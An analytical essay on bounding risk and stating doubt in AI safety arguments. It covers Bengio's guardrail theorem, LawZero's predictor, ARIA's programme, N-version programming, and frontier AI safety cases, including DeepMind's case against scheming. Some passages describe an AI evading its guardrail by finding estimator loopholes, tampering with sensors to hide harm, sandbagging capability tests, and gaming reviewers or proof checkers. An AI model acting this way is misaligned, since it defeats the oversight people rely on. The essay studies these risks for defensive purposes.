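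If a single reward is too high, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The limit is roughly the expected average reward of the best arm. An arm with exactly that average would cause an explosion half the time, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. The team designed this conflict to resemble the situation of a user whose profits are at odds with safety. An episode lasted at most 25 steps and also ended early if the guardrail blocked every arm. The team averaged the results over 10,000 episodes.

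For comparison, one guardrail "cheated" by using the true list. It allowed almost no explosions when the threshold C was low enough, but many when C was 0.1. If every action had a 0.1 chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 steps would be

1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93

Even perfect knowledge of the risks does not help if the threshold C is too high. To keep the total risk over 25 steps to 1 percent, C would have to be about 0.0004.

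The cautious guardrail's results depended heavily on α. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but also little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely blocked an action and explosions were common. Raising α increased the reward up to a point, but with C at 0.1, early explosions eventually lowered it. With α in the middle, the guardrail performed much like one that averaged over the theories. Sometimes it had more explosions and less reward than the averaging guardrail, and sometimes the reverse.

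Each list has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing when α is above about 0.001. In a separate test with larger values of α, the guardrail's estimate was at least as high as the true risk far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the estimate was usually too low when α was large. The guardrail did well overall because it did well on less dangerous actions, so a good average can hide failures on the most dangerous ones.

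### The total risk over many actions

A limit on each action does not directly limit the risk of running the system. Suppose the guardrail accepts n actions. Harm can occur in three ways:

- An assumption behind the theorem is false.
- The assumptions are true, but misleading data make the true theory implausible. This has a probability of at most δ.
- The assumptions are true and the true theory remains plausible, but an accepted action causes harm anyway. Each action has at most a probability C of doing so, which makes at most nC for all of them.

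The total risk is therefore limited by

P(harm) ≤ nC + δ + P(an assumption fails)

Which term is largest depends on the system. The following figures are illustrative.

| Actions, n | Threshold, C | nC | δ | Chance that an assumption fails | Upper limit on total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.051 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 1 million | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 0.001 | 0.05 | None below 1 |
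| 1 million | 10⁻⁹ | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.052 |

The third row shows that a one-in-a-million threshold is useless for a million actions. In the fourth row, a stricter threshold solves that problem, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from doubt about the assumptions. Making the threshold another thousand times stricter would lower the total only from 0.052 to 0.051, while halving that doubt would lower it to 0.027.

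So the computed bound includes part of its own chance of being wrong, namely δ, the chance that the data mislead the system. It does not include the chance that an assumption fails, which someone has to estimate separately.

The inequality treats harm as certain if an assumption fails, as does the worst-case version of Ord and colleagues' formula. If harm would follow in only one in ten such cases, the last term in the fourth row would drop from 0.05 to 0.005 and the total to 0.007. The one-in-ten figure would need its own evidence, and it would be a poor guess if the AI were looking for actions that the guardrail misjudges.

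### If the true theory is missing

The most important assumption is realizability: the true description of the world must be among the theories the system considers and have a prior above zero. An example in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* shows what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose a coin is fair, but the system considers only two theories, that heads comes up 90 percent of the time or 10 percent. Each extra head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by nine. After 55 heads and 45 tails, an ordinary result for a fair coin, the odds are

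9¹⁰ ≈ 3.5 billion to one

in favour of a false theory. If tails would cause harm and α is one in a million, only the first theory is plausible. The guardrail then estimates the risk at 0.1 when it is really 0.5. More data would not solve the problem, because the system would keep swinging between near certainty in one false theory and near certainty in the other.

The assumption is hard to satisfy even when the system considers infinitely many theories. If the truth depends on a constant that could take any value in a range, a prior spread smoothly over that range gives each exact value a probability of zero. The proofs therefore use a countable set of theories, meaning one that could be written as a list, possibly an endless one.

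*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that assuming realizability makes the guarantee circular. To check that assumption for a system that acts in the open world, someone would have to verify that its world model is adequate in every way relevant to harm, which the essay argues is the same safety problem the bound was meant to solve. It also argues that if the assumption fails, no weaker version of the bound holds.

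This criticism is largely right, but it understates what the theorem achieves. The theorem requires only that the true theory be somewhere in the set, and it is easier to believe that a very large set contains the true theory than that any single model is true. However, the true theory usually has a smaller prior in a larger set, so α must be smaller and the guardrail blocks more harmless actions. The lack of a fallback when the true theory is missing from the set is a more serious problem. The paper notes that, for independent data, probability then concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, but a theory can fit ordinary observations very well and still be wrong about a rare disaster.

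The essay calls the paper a "precise, honest first step" and does not present its criticism as a refutation. The paper suggests looking for bounds that need only partial explanations of the data, much as people without a complete theory of the world still imagine what could go wrong.

### Tampering and estimation errors

The system learns about harm from records, which may be wrong. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the records will show harm. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data can favour the first over the second.

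Suppose the AI proposes to disable a sensor and then do something that would damage a building. The theory about actual harm might give a 0.9 probability of harm, and the theory about records might give zero. If the guardrail had learned only the second theory, it would allow the action. The damage would go unrecorded, and the new data would count as evidence for the wrong theory. The true theory would stop describing the data the system receives, so the guarantee would no longer hold.

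A small α offers some protection. With high probability, both theories remain plausible until the records first fail, so the most cautious estimate for this action is at least 0.9. If the true theory also counts tampering itself as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. The guardrail must block every attempt, because a single failure may make the true theory look implausible.

The theorem also assumes exact posteriors, which no computer could calculate for a realistic set of theories, so a neural network would have to estimate them. If its estimate of the highest plausible risk could be too low by up to e, the first term of the inequality would become n(C + e). For a million actions with C at 10⁻⁹, an e of 10⁻⁶ would raise that term from 0.001 to about 1.

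Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, emphasises that the estimates can approach the true posteriors as computing power grows, so safety might improve along with capability. But he also asks how developers could ensure that the AI proposing the actions has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. Searching for loopholes can make a rare error likely. If the guardrail wrongly accepts one in 10,000 dangerous actions, an AI that tries 10,000 independent variants has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one accepted.

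### LawZero's newer bound

Bengio is now scientific director of LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit developing Scientist AI, which is meant to predict events honestly without having goals of its own. Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for other AI systems. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) sets out the case for its safety.

The design has two main features. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them. Training also never rewards the predictor for the effects its answers have on the world, so Bengio and colleagues argue that nothing in training directly encourages it to manipulate people.

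The paper then limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway. "Dangerous" means that using the predictor with its guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount. Training starts from random settings and adjusts them to reduce a measure of error. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly chosen ones with similar errors, and M the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Then:

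P(dangerous predictor) ≤ M × R

If R were 10⁻¹² and M were 1,000, for example, the chance would be at most one in a billion. But Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. They give reasons to expect both to be small, but the theorem gives no numerical bound without values for R and M.

Their main reason for expecting a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail watches over a mental-health chatbot and must misjudge 100 risky turns with each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 makes each error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is

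0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰

They say that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. The real share could be far larger, because one fault can cause many errors. If one predictor in a million consistently fails to recognise a certain kind of manipulation, and that failure is enough to cause all 10,000 errors, the share is at least 10⁻⁶.

The proposed test of the argument is also one-sided. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar errors. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not establish it.

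The new theorem does not need realizability because it measures harm by the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign given the prior and the training data, whereas the older bound limits the true probability of harm. If the data contain no sign of some hazard, even a perfect predictor may miss it. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the data are good enough, so doubt about this has to be added to the bound separately.

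Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that many small risks may add up to a large one. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the logarithm of the odds of harm by more than a set amount. If that amount is 0.001 and 10,000 answers each add that much, the logarithm rises by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Odds of one in a billion would become about one in 45,000. They say developers must check or assume that the total stays acceptable, and suggest giving the system a risk budget to divide among its answers.

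LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the paper's result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". The case does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger systems that use the predictor to act. The last exclusion matters because LawZero is already working on such systems.

### ARIA's change of plan

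The largest attempt described here to put guaranteed safe AI into practice is a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple, who designed the programme and was its first director, had suggested in *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) that combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs might make powerful AI safe to use. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. The programme's leaders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

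ARIA changed the plan as AI improved faster than expected. It stopped choosing a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. In an interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said he expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon without this work, and thought the selection would probably have ended with no winner. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the work to tools for modelling and proof.

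Nora Ammann, who took over as director, published a new plan in May 2026. She said in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. As of December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects with £22 million in funding, on subjects ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, although existing ones could finish. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

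The new focus makes the guarantees easier to justify. Engineers can describe a piece of software and its surroundings much more completely than they can describe a general-purpose AI's effects on the world, so their assumptions are less likely to be wrong. But these projects will not test whether a world model can be good enough to support a guarantee for a general-purpose AI.

Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. Her plan therefore includes tools that look for hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and monitors that check during operation whether new observations still fit the world model. If the observations do not fit, a simpler backup controller could take over. This would lower P(X|¬A), the probability of harm when the argument is flawed, but only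 if the flaw affects something the monitor can measure before the harm occurs.

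## How much do independent arguments and checks help?

A simpler backup controller limits the harm if a safety argument is wrong. A second argument for the same conclusion makes it more likely that at least one sound argument supports it. Giddings and Mangano, for example, gave three arguments about black holes. Ord and colleagues point out that each further independent argument shrinks the set of cases where the reasoning has failed, shown as a grey strip in their diagram.

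How much it shrinks depends on whether the arguments tend to fail together. With ¬A₁ and ¬A₂ for the events that the two arguments are flawed,

P(¬A₁ and ¬A₂) = P(¬A₁) × P(¬A₂|¬A₁)

If each argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Now suppose that 5 percent of the flaws are shared, perhaps because both arguments use the same faulty measurement. The chance becomes

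(0.05 × 10⁻³) + (0.95 × 10⁻³)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵

which is about 50 times higher. Nearly all of it comes from the shared flaws, so a third argument that relied on the same measurement would hardly help. Cutting the shared part from 5 percent to 1 percent would lower the chance to about 10⁻⁵.

Two arguments that a system is safe are also linked because they share a conclusion. If the system is dangerous, both must be flawed, so the chance that both are flawed cannot be lower than the chance that the system is dangerous. Anyone who gives each argument a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed and multiplies the two therefore assumes that the chance of danger is at most one in a million, which is what the arguments were supposed to establish.

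### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known evidence on independence comes from software. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several people write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote of their outputs. The method can make a system extremely reliable if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random test cases and compared their results with those of a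 reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

Six of the versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two of the tests eight versions failed.

In the published counts, the average single version failed about 700 times, and the average pair of versions failed together about 13 times. A system that fails only when both of its versions fail would therefore have been about 50 times as reliable as one with a single version. If failures had been independent, it would have been about 1,900 times as reliable.

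Some pairs did much worse than the average. One version from Virginia failed 323 tests. One from California failed 936, including all 323 that the Virginian version failed, so adding it as a backup would have prevented none of the Virginian version's failures.

About half of the 45 faults in the programs involved more than one version. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot about 180. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others. Or testing may remove unusual mistakes more easily and leave the common ones behind.

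Review could have the same effect on safety arguments. Suppose that 10 percent of flaws are common ones, which most experts would make, and that reviewers catch 10 percent of these but 90 percent of the unusual ones. Of every 100 flaws, nine common and nine unusual ones remain. Review has removed most of the flaws, but half of those left are common, so a second argument that has passed a similar review is more likely to share them.

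Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their result might not extend to other programs. The programs in their experiment had at most about 1,000 lines each, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

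Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, point out that testing cannot justify assuming that software versions fail independently in the most critical systems, where failure rates must be extremely low. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 demands, independence implies that they fail together once in ten billion. Confirming this with 95 percent confidence would take about 30 billion tests without a joint failure.

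### A simple channel that may be perfect

People who never communicate can still produce programs that fail together, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Suppose that one input in 100 is hard, and that each of two versions fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and on none of the easy ones. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. But the chance that both fail on the same input is

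0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴

or a hundred times what independence would imply.

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a way around this problem. Its example is the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, which has two protection systems, or channels, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary channel has about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody would believe that it is free of faults. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler, and engineers might plausibly claim that its design has no faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect".

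Let p be the probability that the complex channel fails when the reactor needs it, and q the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. A perfect channel never fails, so the system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. If p and q are known, the probability that the system fails is at most p × q.

Multiplying is justified here because a difficult emergency makes the complex channel more likely to fail but does not affect whether the simple channel contains a fault. The result holds even if a faulty simple channel would fail every time the complex one does.

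In practice nobody knows p and q exactly, and doubts about them may be linked. The engineers may have misunderstood what both channels are supposed to do, for example. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a separate term, C, for the probability of a problem common to both channels. With C at 10⁻⁵, p at 10⁻³ and q at 10⁻², the limit is

10⁻⁵ + (10⁻³ × 10⁻²) = 2 × 10⁻⁵

If the engineers improved both channels until p and q were 10⁻⁴, the product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be just over 10⁻⁵. Guidance for Britain's nuclear industry recommends that assessors never claim a probability below 10⁻⁵ for common faults.

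In 2005, a common fault defeated several layers of protection on an Airbus A340. Two computers controlled the flow of fuel between the tanks, and the one that seemed healthier sent the commands. Both had known faults, and the fault in the one sending commands kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device also monitored the fuel, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both computers had failed. Two engines stopped over Europe, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby trace the failure to a mistaken idea of how to judge a computer's health, which affected both the fuel computers and the warning system.

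A small, verified program that can shut down a much more complex AI has a similar structure. The bound p × q applies only if it can detect every dangerous situation and the AI cannot interfere with the program. Doubt about either condition belongs in C.

### Good news that lowers confidence

Some safety standards recommend an argument with two "legs", such as a mathematical proof and a series of tests. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled an expert who wants to show that a program fails less than once in 1,000 demands. For one leg, engineers verify that the program meets its specification. For the other, they run thousands of tests without a failure. Either leg can mislead, because the specification or the oracle (the procedure that decides whether the program passed a test) may be wrong.

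In one example, the expert has 12 percent doubt about the claim after seeing either leg of the argument alone and 4.5 percent after seeing both. Multiplying the two doubts would give 1.4 percent. In another example, the doubt is 12 percent with verification alone, 7.4 percent with testing alone and 6.2 percent with both, so verification adds little to testing.

In a third example, the remaining doubt depends heavily on whether the weaknesses coincide. The expert thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the specification is wrong. After both legs succeed, the doubt is 0.022 percent if the oracle would be right whenever the specification is wrong, but 9.8 percent, more than 400 times as much, if the oracle would be wrong too. An assessor who examined each leg separately might never ask which of these is closer to the truth.

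Adding a second successful leg to an argument can even lower confidence. In one case Littlewood and Wright found, an expert starts with 80 percent confidence, which rises to 96.6 percent after a successful verification alone and to 99.96 percent after 10,006 successful tests alone. With both, confidence is only 96.7 percent, about 3 points lower than with just the tests.

This happens because the expert thinks a program written to a correct specification has only about a 1 percent chance of being perfect, and would therefore seldom pass verification. The model also assumes, pessimistically, that every program passes when the specification is wrong. A pass therefore raises the expert's probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04 percent to 3.7 percent. If the specification is wrong, the oracle is probably wrong too, so the successful tests no longer provide much evidence that the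 program is correct.

Littlewood and Wright concede that some of the numbers in this example may be unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts ever have such beliefs. But the problem is familiar. If a check has approved everything so far, either everything was good or the check doesn't work. Planting a known error can help show which is true, as it did when the deliberately damaged version of IronFleet still passed verification.

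### A weaker claim in reserve

A second argument that makes a weaker claim than the first can also be useful. Bloomfield and colleagues conservatively assume that the system always fails if the belief about its failure rate is wrong. Under their rule, a belief in a failure rate of y, held with doubt x, therefore supports only a claimed failure rate of x + y − xy.

A backup argument can replace that assumption. Suppose that the main argument puts the failure rate at 10⁻⁷, with 1 percent doubt. By itself it supports a claim of only about one in 100. Now suppose that separate evidence shows that the rate is at most 10⁻⁴ even if the main argument is wrong. The worst case becomes

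(0.99 × 10⁻⁷) + (0.01 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶

which is about 9,000 times better. If the backup has a 1 percent chance of failing whenever the main argument fails, the worst case rises to about 10⁻⁴, which is still a hundredfold improvement.

Strigini (2025) remarks in later slides that such material would be superfluous if the main claim were certain, but that regulators are happy to see it, and he thinks the regulators are right. The main claim can be wrong even after a thorough assessment. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) mentions the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples. Strigini adds that a backup argument mainly limits the risk early in a system's life and stops helping once a record of safe operation has accumulated.

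A record without failures is stronger evidence if the system may have no faults. In the 2011 analysis by Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 99 percent confident that the failure rate is below 0.0005. However long the system runs without a failure, the conservative bound never falls below 0.0005, because the expert has given no reason to believe the rate is lower. If the expert also gives a 90 percent probability that the system has no faults, 1,000 demands without a failure lower the bound to 0.000032. Such a belief is easier to defend for a very simple device than for a large neural network.

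### Replication and opposed teams

Ord and colleagues recommended that other people repeat the calculations and that analysts use separate theories and models to estimate the same risk. They also recommended testing an argument's predictions about smaller accidents where possible. They proposed that a "blue" team try to assess the risk objectively while a "red" team of devil's advocates tries to show that the risk is real, with the two teams criticising each other over several rounds. They wrote that such methods could often reduce the probability of error "by several orders of magnitude", but they offered no data for this.

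The missile experiment suggests a smaller benefit, at least for a single replication. The average pair of programs failed together about 50 times less often than a single program failed, which is less than two orders of magnitude. Repeating a calculation also leaves the theory and model untouched. In an earlier example, an argument had a 0.1 percent chance of an inadequate theory, a 1 percent chance of an inadequate model and a 0.5 percent chance of a mistaken calculation, or about 1.6 percent in all. If replication removed nine tenths of the calculation errors and a separately built model removed nine tenths of the modelling errors, the total would be

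0.1% + 0.1% + 0.05% = 0.25%

This is only about a sixfold improvement, and 40 percent of the remaining chance comes from the theory that both teams accept.

Testing predictions is probably the most independent check, because a measurement can contradict a theory even if every expert believes it. The yield of Castle Bravo revealed that the designers had left something out. But this check can't be used for the worst catastrophes, because nobody can wait to see whether they happen.

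A red team helps most with omissions and wishful thinking, since its members succeed by finding what others overlooked. Critics of the RHIC reports did this although nobody had appointed them. But Tegmark and Bostrom found the gap in the evidence from survival only after the collider had run for five years, so the lack of that objection at the start was weak evidence that the argument was sound.

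How much a red team's silence is worth depends on how many flaws it would have found. Suppose an argument has a 5 percent chance of a serious flaw, and the team would find such a flaw 60 percent of the time. If it finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to

(0.05 × 0.4) ÷ (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95) ≈ 0.021

A second team with the same success rate would lower the chance that the argument is flawed from 2.1 percent to 0.8 percent if the flaws it missed were independent of those the first team missed. If it missed exactly the same flaws, the chance would stay at 2.1 percent, however many experts were on the team.

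Dissent is valuable for the same reason. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 safety experts to judge the same system. Three estimated a very high failure rate, while the other nine were about 90 percent confident that it would fail less than once in 100 demands. A majority vote would have hidden this disagreement, even though the three may have noticed something the rest missed.

### When AI writes or reviews the argument

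The main obstacle to N-version programming used to be that N versions took about N times as much work. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with it again now that language models can write programs with little work. Safety arguments are also becoming easier to produce, since a developer can ask an AI for ten arguments and have other AIs review them all. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests that several diverse sub-arguments might improve confidence in a safety case.

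Ten arguments from one model may be much less diverse than ten from different people. The students in the missile experiment had different educations and worked on two campuses, but still made the same mistakes. Copies of a model have identical training. Models from different companies are also trained on much of the same text, so they may share misconceptions, and some may be trained on each other's output.

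In Litvak's test with planted errors, the AI reviewers together found many more errors than the best of them did alone, so their blind spots overlapped only in part. But every error they all missed was an omission. If AI reviewers in general tend to overlook what is missing, adding more of them will do little to catch omissions.

People and AI systems may complement each other better. AI found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formal theorem statements from the *Annals of Mathematics*, all of which experts had already reviewed. A proof checker applies fixed rules, so persuasive writing cannot sway it. But a second checker won't catch a fault it copied from the first, as happened when the developers of Lean4Lean carried over the faulty part of Lean's original checker.

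The larger danger is selection. Suppose a system is unsafe, so every argument for its safety is flawed, and a reviewer wrongly approves one flawed argument in 100. If an AI writes 100 different arguments and the developer keeps any that pass, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Suppose a reviewer misses 1 percent of flawed arguments. Given 100 flawed arguments, the reviewer has a 63 percent chance of letting at least one through. Adding a second reviewer with the same error rate and independent blind spots reduces that chance to about 1 percent. If the two reviewers share 5 percent of their blind spots, the chance is almost 6 percent. Given 10,000 flawed arguments, even two independent reviewers have a 63 percent chance of letting at least one through.

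A developer can unintentionally select for arguments whose flaws reviewers miss. If the developer sends an argument back for revision until the reviewers are satisfied, the flaws that survive are the ones those reviewers do not notice. If training rewarded the AI for arguments that reviewers approved, much of the selection happened before the developer asked for an argument, and a single draft may be the product of thousands of earlier attempts.

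An author who searches for weaknesses can also defeat checks that rarely fail together by accident. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture passed both Lean and nanoda by exploiting a separate bug in each. An honest mistake would hardly ever have triggered both bugs.

Developers can limit the effect by recording how many arguments the AI produced and how many the reviewers rejected, and by keeping one reviewer out of the process until the end. In the example with 5 percent shared blind spots, that last reviewer would catch about 94 percent of the flawed arguments that the first reviewer had approved, compared with 99 percent if the blind spots were independent. But this works only once for each argument, so if the developer uses the last reviewer's objections to improve the argument, the revised version needs a new reviewer.

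## How do safety cases for today's AI systems state their own doubt?

Reviewers can look for flaws in an argument only if someone has set it out in detail, and a safety case is an established way to do that. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their policies on dangerous AI.

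### From evidence to the top claim

A safety case starts with the claim a developer wants to establish and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Steve Barrett and five others, examines a case whose top claim is that deploying an AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Two subclaims support it, one that the system would not make attackers more effective at conventional attacks and the other that it poses no risk of novel attacks.

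Barrett's team used a method called Assurance 2.0. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), the method's developers, Bloomfield and Rushby, separate what the evidence is from what it means. Suppose testers find that a model solves 2 of 50 hacking tasks. The first claim is this result, and the second is an interpretation of it, for example that the model cannot carry out a serious attack. The step from the first to the second holds only under certain conditions, such as the testers having got the model to do its best. The case records these conditions in a "sideclaim". Bloomfield and Rushby observe that these conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt.

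A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or inadequately supported. In the hacking example, one defeater is that the model may have failed the tasks on purpose. The developer must refute each defeater, or accept it as a remaining doubt and show that it poses negligible risk. Bloomfield and Rushby want the developer to continue until no credible new information would change the conclusion, though they add that even then the conclusion is not certain.

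A probability in a safety case can be part of a claim, as in "the system fails less than once in 10,000 demands", or it can express how confident an assessor is that a claim is true. Barrett's team compares the second kind to the record of a weather forecaster whose predictions of sun are right 19 times out of 20. The 95 percent describes the forecaster's reliability, not the weather. In Ord and colleagues' terms, the first kind resembles P(X|A) and the second is closer to P(A).

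Developers can make a weaker safety claim in exchange for more confidence in it. For example, an argument for "no risk" might deserve 90 percent confidence, while an argument for "at most a 1 percent risk" might deserve 99 percent. In the worst case, where harm is certain whenever the argument fails, the total risk would be 10 percent with the stronger claim but about 2 percent with the weaker one.

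### Combining the doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend two ways of calculating confidence in a claim from confidence in its subclaims. One multiplies the confidences, which is correct if the subclaims are independent and all of them must be true. The other adds the doubts, where doubt is 1 minus confidence. Adding doubts is more pessimistic, but it doesn't overstate confidence even if the subclaims are related.

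Barrett's team tried both on a fragment of the cyberattack case with seven components. To reach 95 percent confidence in the overall claim, they needed about 99.3 percent in each component:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

7 × 0.007 ≈ 0.05

They expected that much confidence to be very hard to justify for judgements about the future, and even harder for a complete case. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) gives the sizes of six published cases, including one for a protection system at the LHC. The cases contain an average of 131 items, counting both pieces of evidence and remaining doubts. If confidence in each item were 99.3 percent, multiplying these confidences would leave about 40 percent confidence in the top claim, and adding up the 0.7 percent doubts would leave about 8 percent.

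Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either calculation for general use. They found that the results were always very low at the top of a case and hardly depended on how the argument worked. A claim's subclaims may cover different circumstances, or they may address the same worry in different ways so that each adds confidence.

Suppose a program might have a bug. There is a 90 percent chance that testing has ruled it out and an 80 percent chance that an automatic analysis of the code has. Only one of the two checks has to succeed, so the chance that the bug has been ruled out is 98 percent if the checks are independent, and at least 90 percent however closely they are related. Multiplying the two chances would be a mistake here, because it gives 72 percent, which is less than testing provides by itself.

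The new method chooses the calculation according to how the subclaims support their parent claim. When the assessor doesn't know how closely the subclaims are related, it uses simple limits, like the 90 percent in this example. Bloomfield and Rushby keep the older calculations for some steps and calculate confidence only after checking the argument's logic and looking for defeaters.

A single probability can also hide how much evidence there is. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, therefore divide an assessor's opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r favourable results and s unfavourable ones, the three parts are usually

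belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

Before any tests, belief and disbelief are both 0 and uncertainty is 1. After 49 favourable and 49 unfavourable results, belief and disbelief are both 0.49 and uncertainty is 0.02. If the assessor started from a probability of 0.5, a single probability would be 0.5 in both situations, although the assessor needs more tests in the first and an explanation of the failures in the second.

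For each step in an argument, Herd and colleagues also ask how much to believe the conclusion if the premise is true, and how much if it is false. The second answer corresponds to P(X|¬A), so an assessor using this method has to consider what happens when part of the argument fails.

### Estimating and ranking the doubts

All these calculations start from estimates. In the Delphi method, experts estimate a quantity separately, see each other's answers and reasons, and revise their estimates over several rounds. Barrett's team replaced the experts with language models. Anyone can repeat such an exercise and read the models' reasoning, which is seldom possible with a human panel.

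But getting the same answer twice doesn't show that the answer is right. The test Alexander suggested for people would also work here. Researchers could ask the panel many questions with known answers and check how often it is right when it claims 99 percent confidence.

Barrett's team also proposed a way for developers to decide which defeaters to investigate first, based on how likely each is to be correct, how much it would lower confidence in the top claim, whether it would break the argument's logic, and how much work it would take to resolve. For example, one defeater might have a 30 percent chance of being correct, lower confidence by 10 percentage points if it is, and take ten days to investigate. Another might have a 5 percent chance, lower confidence by 40 points, and take one day. The expected loss of confidence is 3 points for the first and 2 for the second, but the second takes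 a tenth of the time, so it makes sense to investigate it first.

Diemert and Weber estimated how long it takes to calculate confidence for a whole case. They compared three methods, but not those of Barrett's team or Bloomfield and Rushby. For a case with about 350 parts, they predicted 13 hours with Certus, which describes belief in words from "reject" to "certain", and 14 hours with a network of probabilities. They predicted 26 hours with a method built on Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted.

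These figures come from a model, not from timing real users. Diemert and Weber assumed that judging a piece of evidence takes five minutes and that each decision about a step in the argument takes 30 seconds. Judging the evidence accounts for 11 of the 13 hours with Certus. If each piece took an hour instead, the total would be about 134 hours. Even that would be a modest amount of work for a company deploying an AI that might cause a catastrophe.

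### DeepMind's case against scheming

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case for their model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It claims that the model is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The argument has two parts:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and what circumstances it is in, and the stealth of the most skilled humans.
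2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of the case by a six-person team led by Barrett, which took about four months of working time. The reviewers praised DeepMind for stating its argument unusually clearly and publishing its tests, but they found serious problems, mostly in the first part of the argument.

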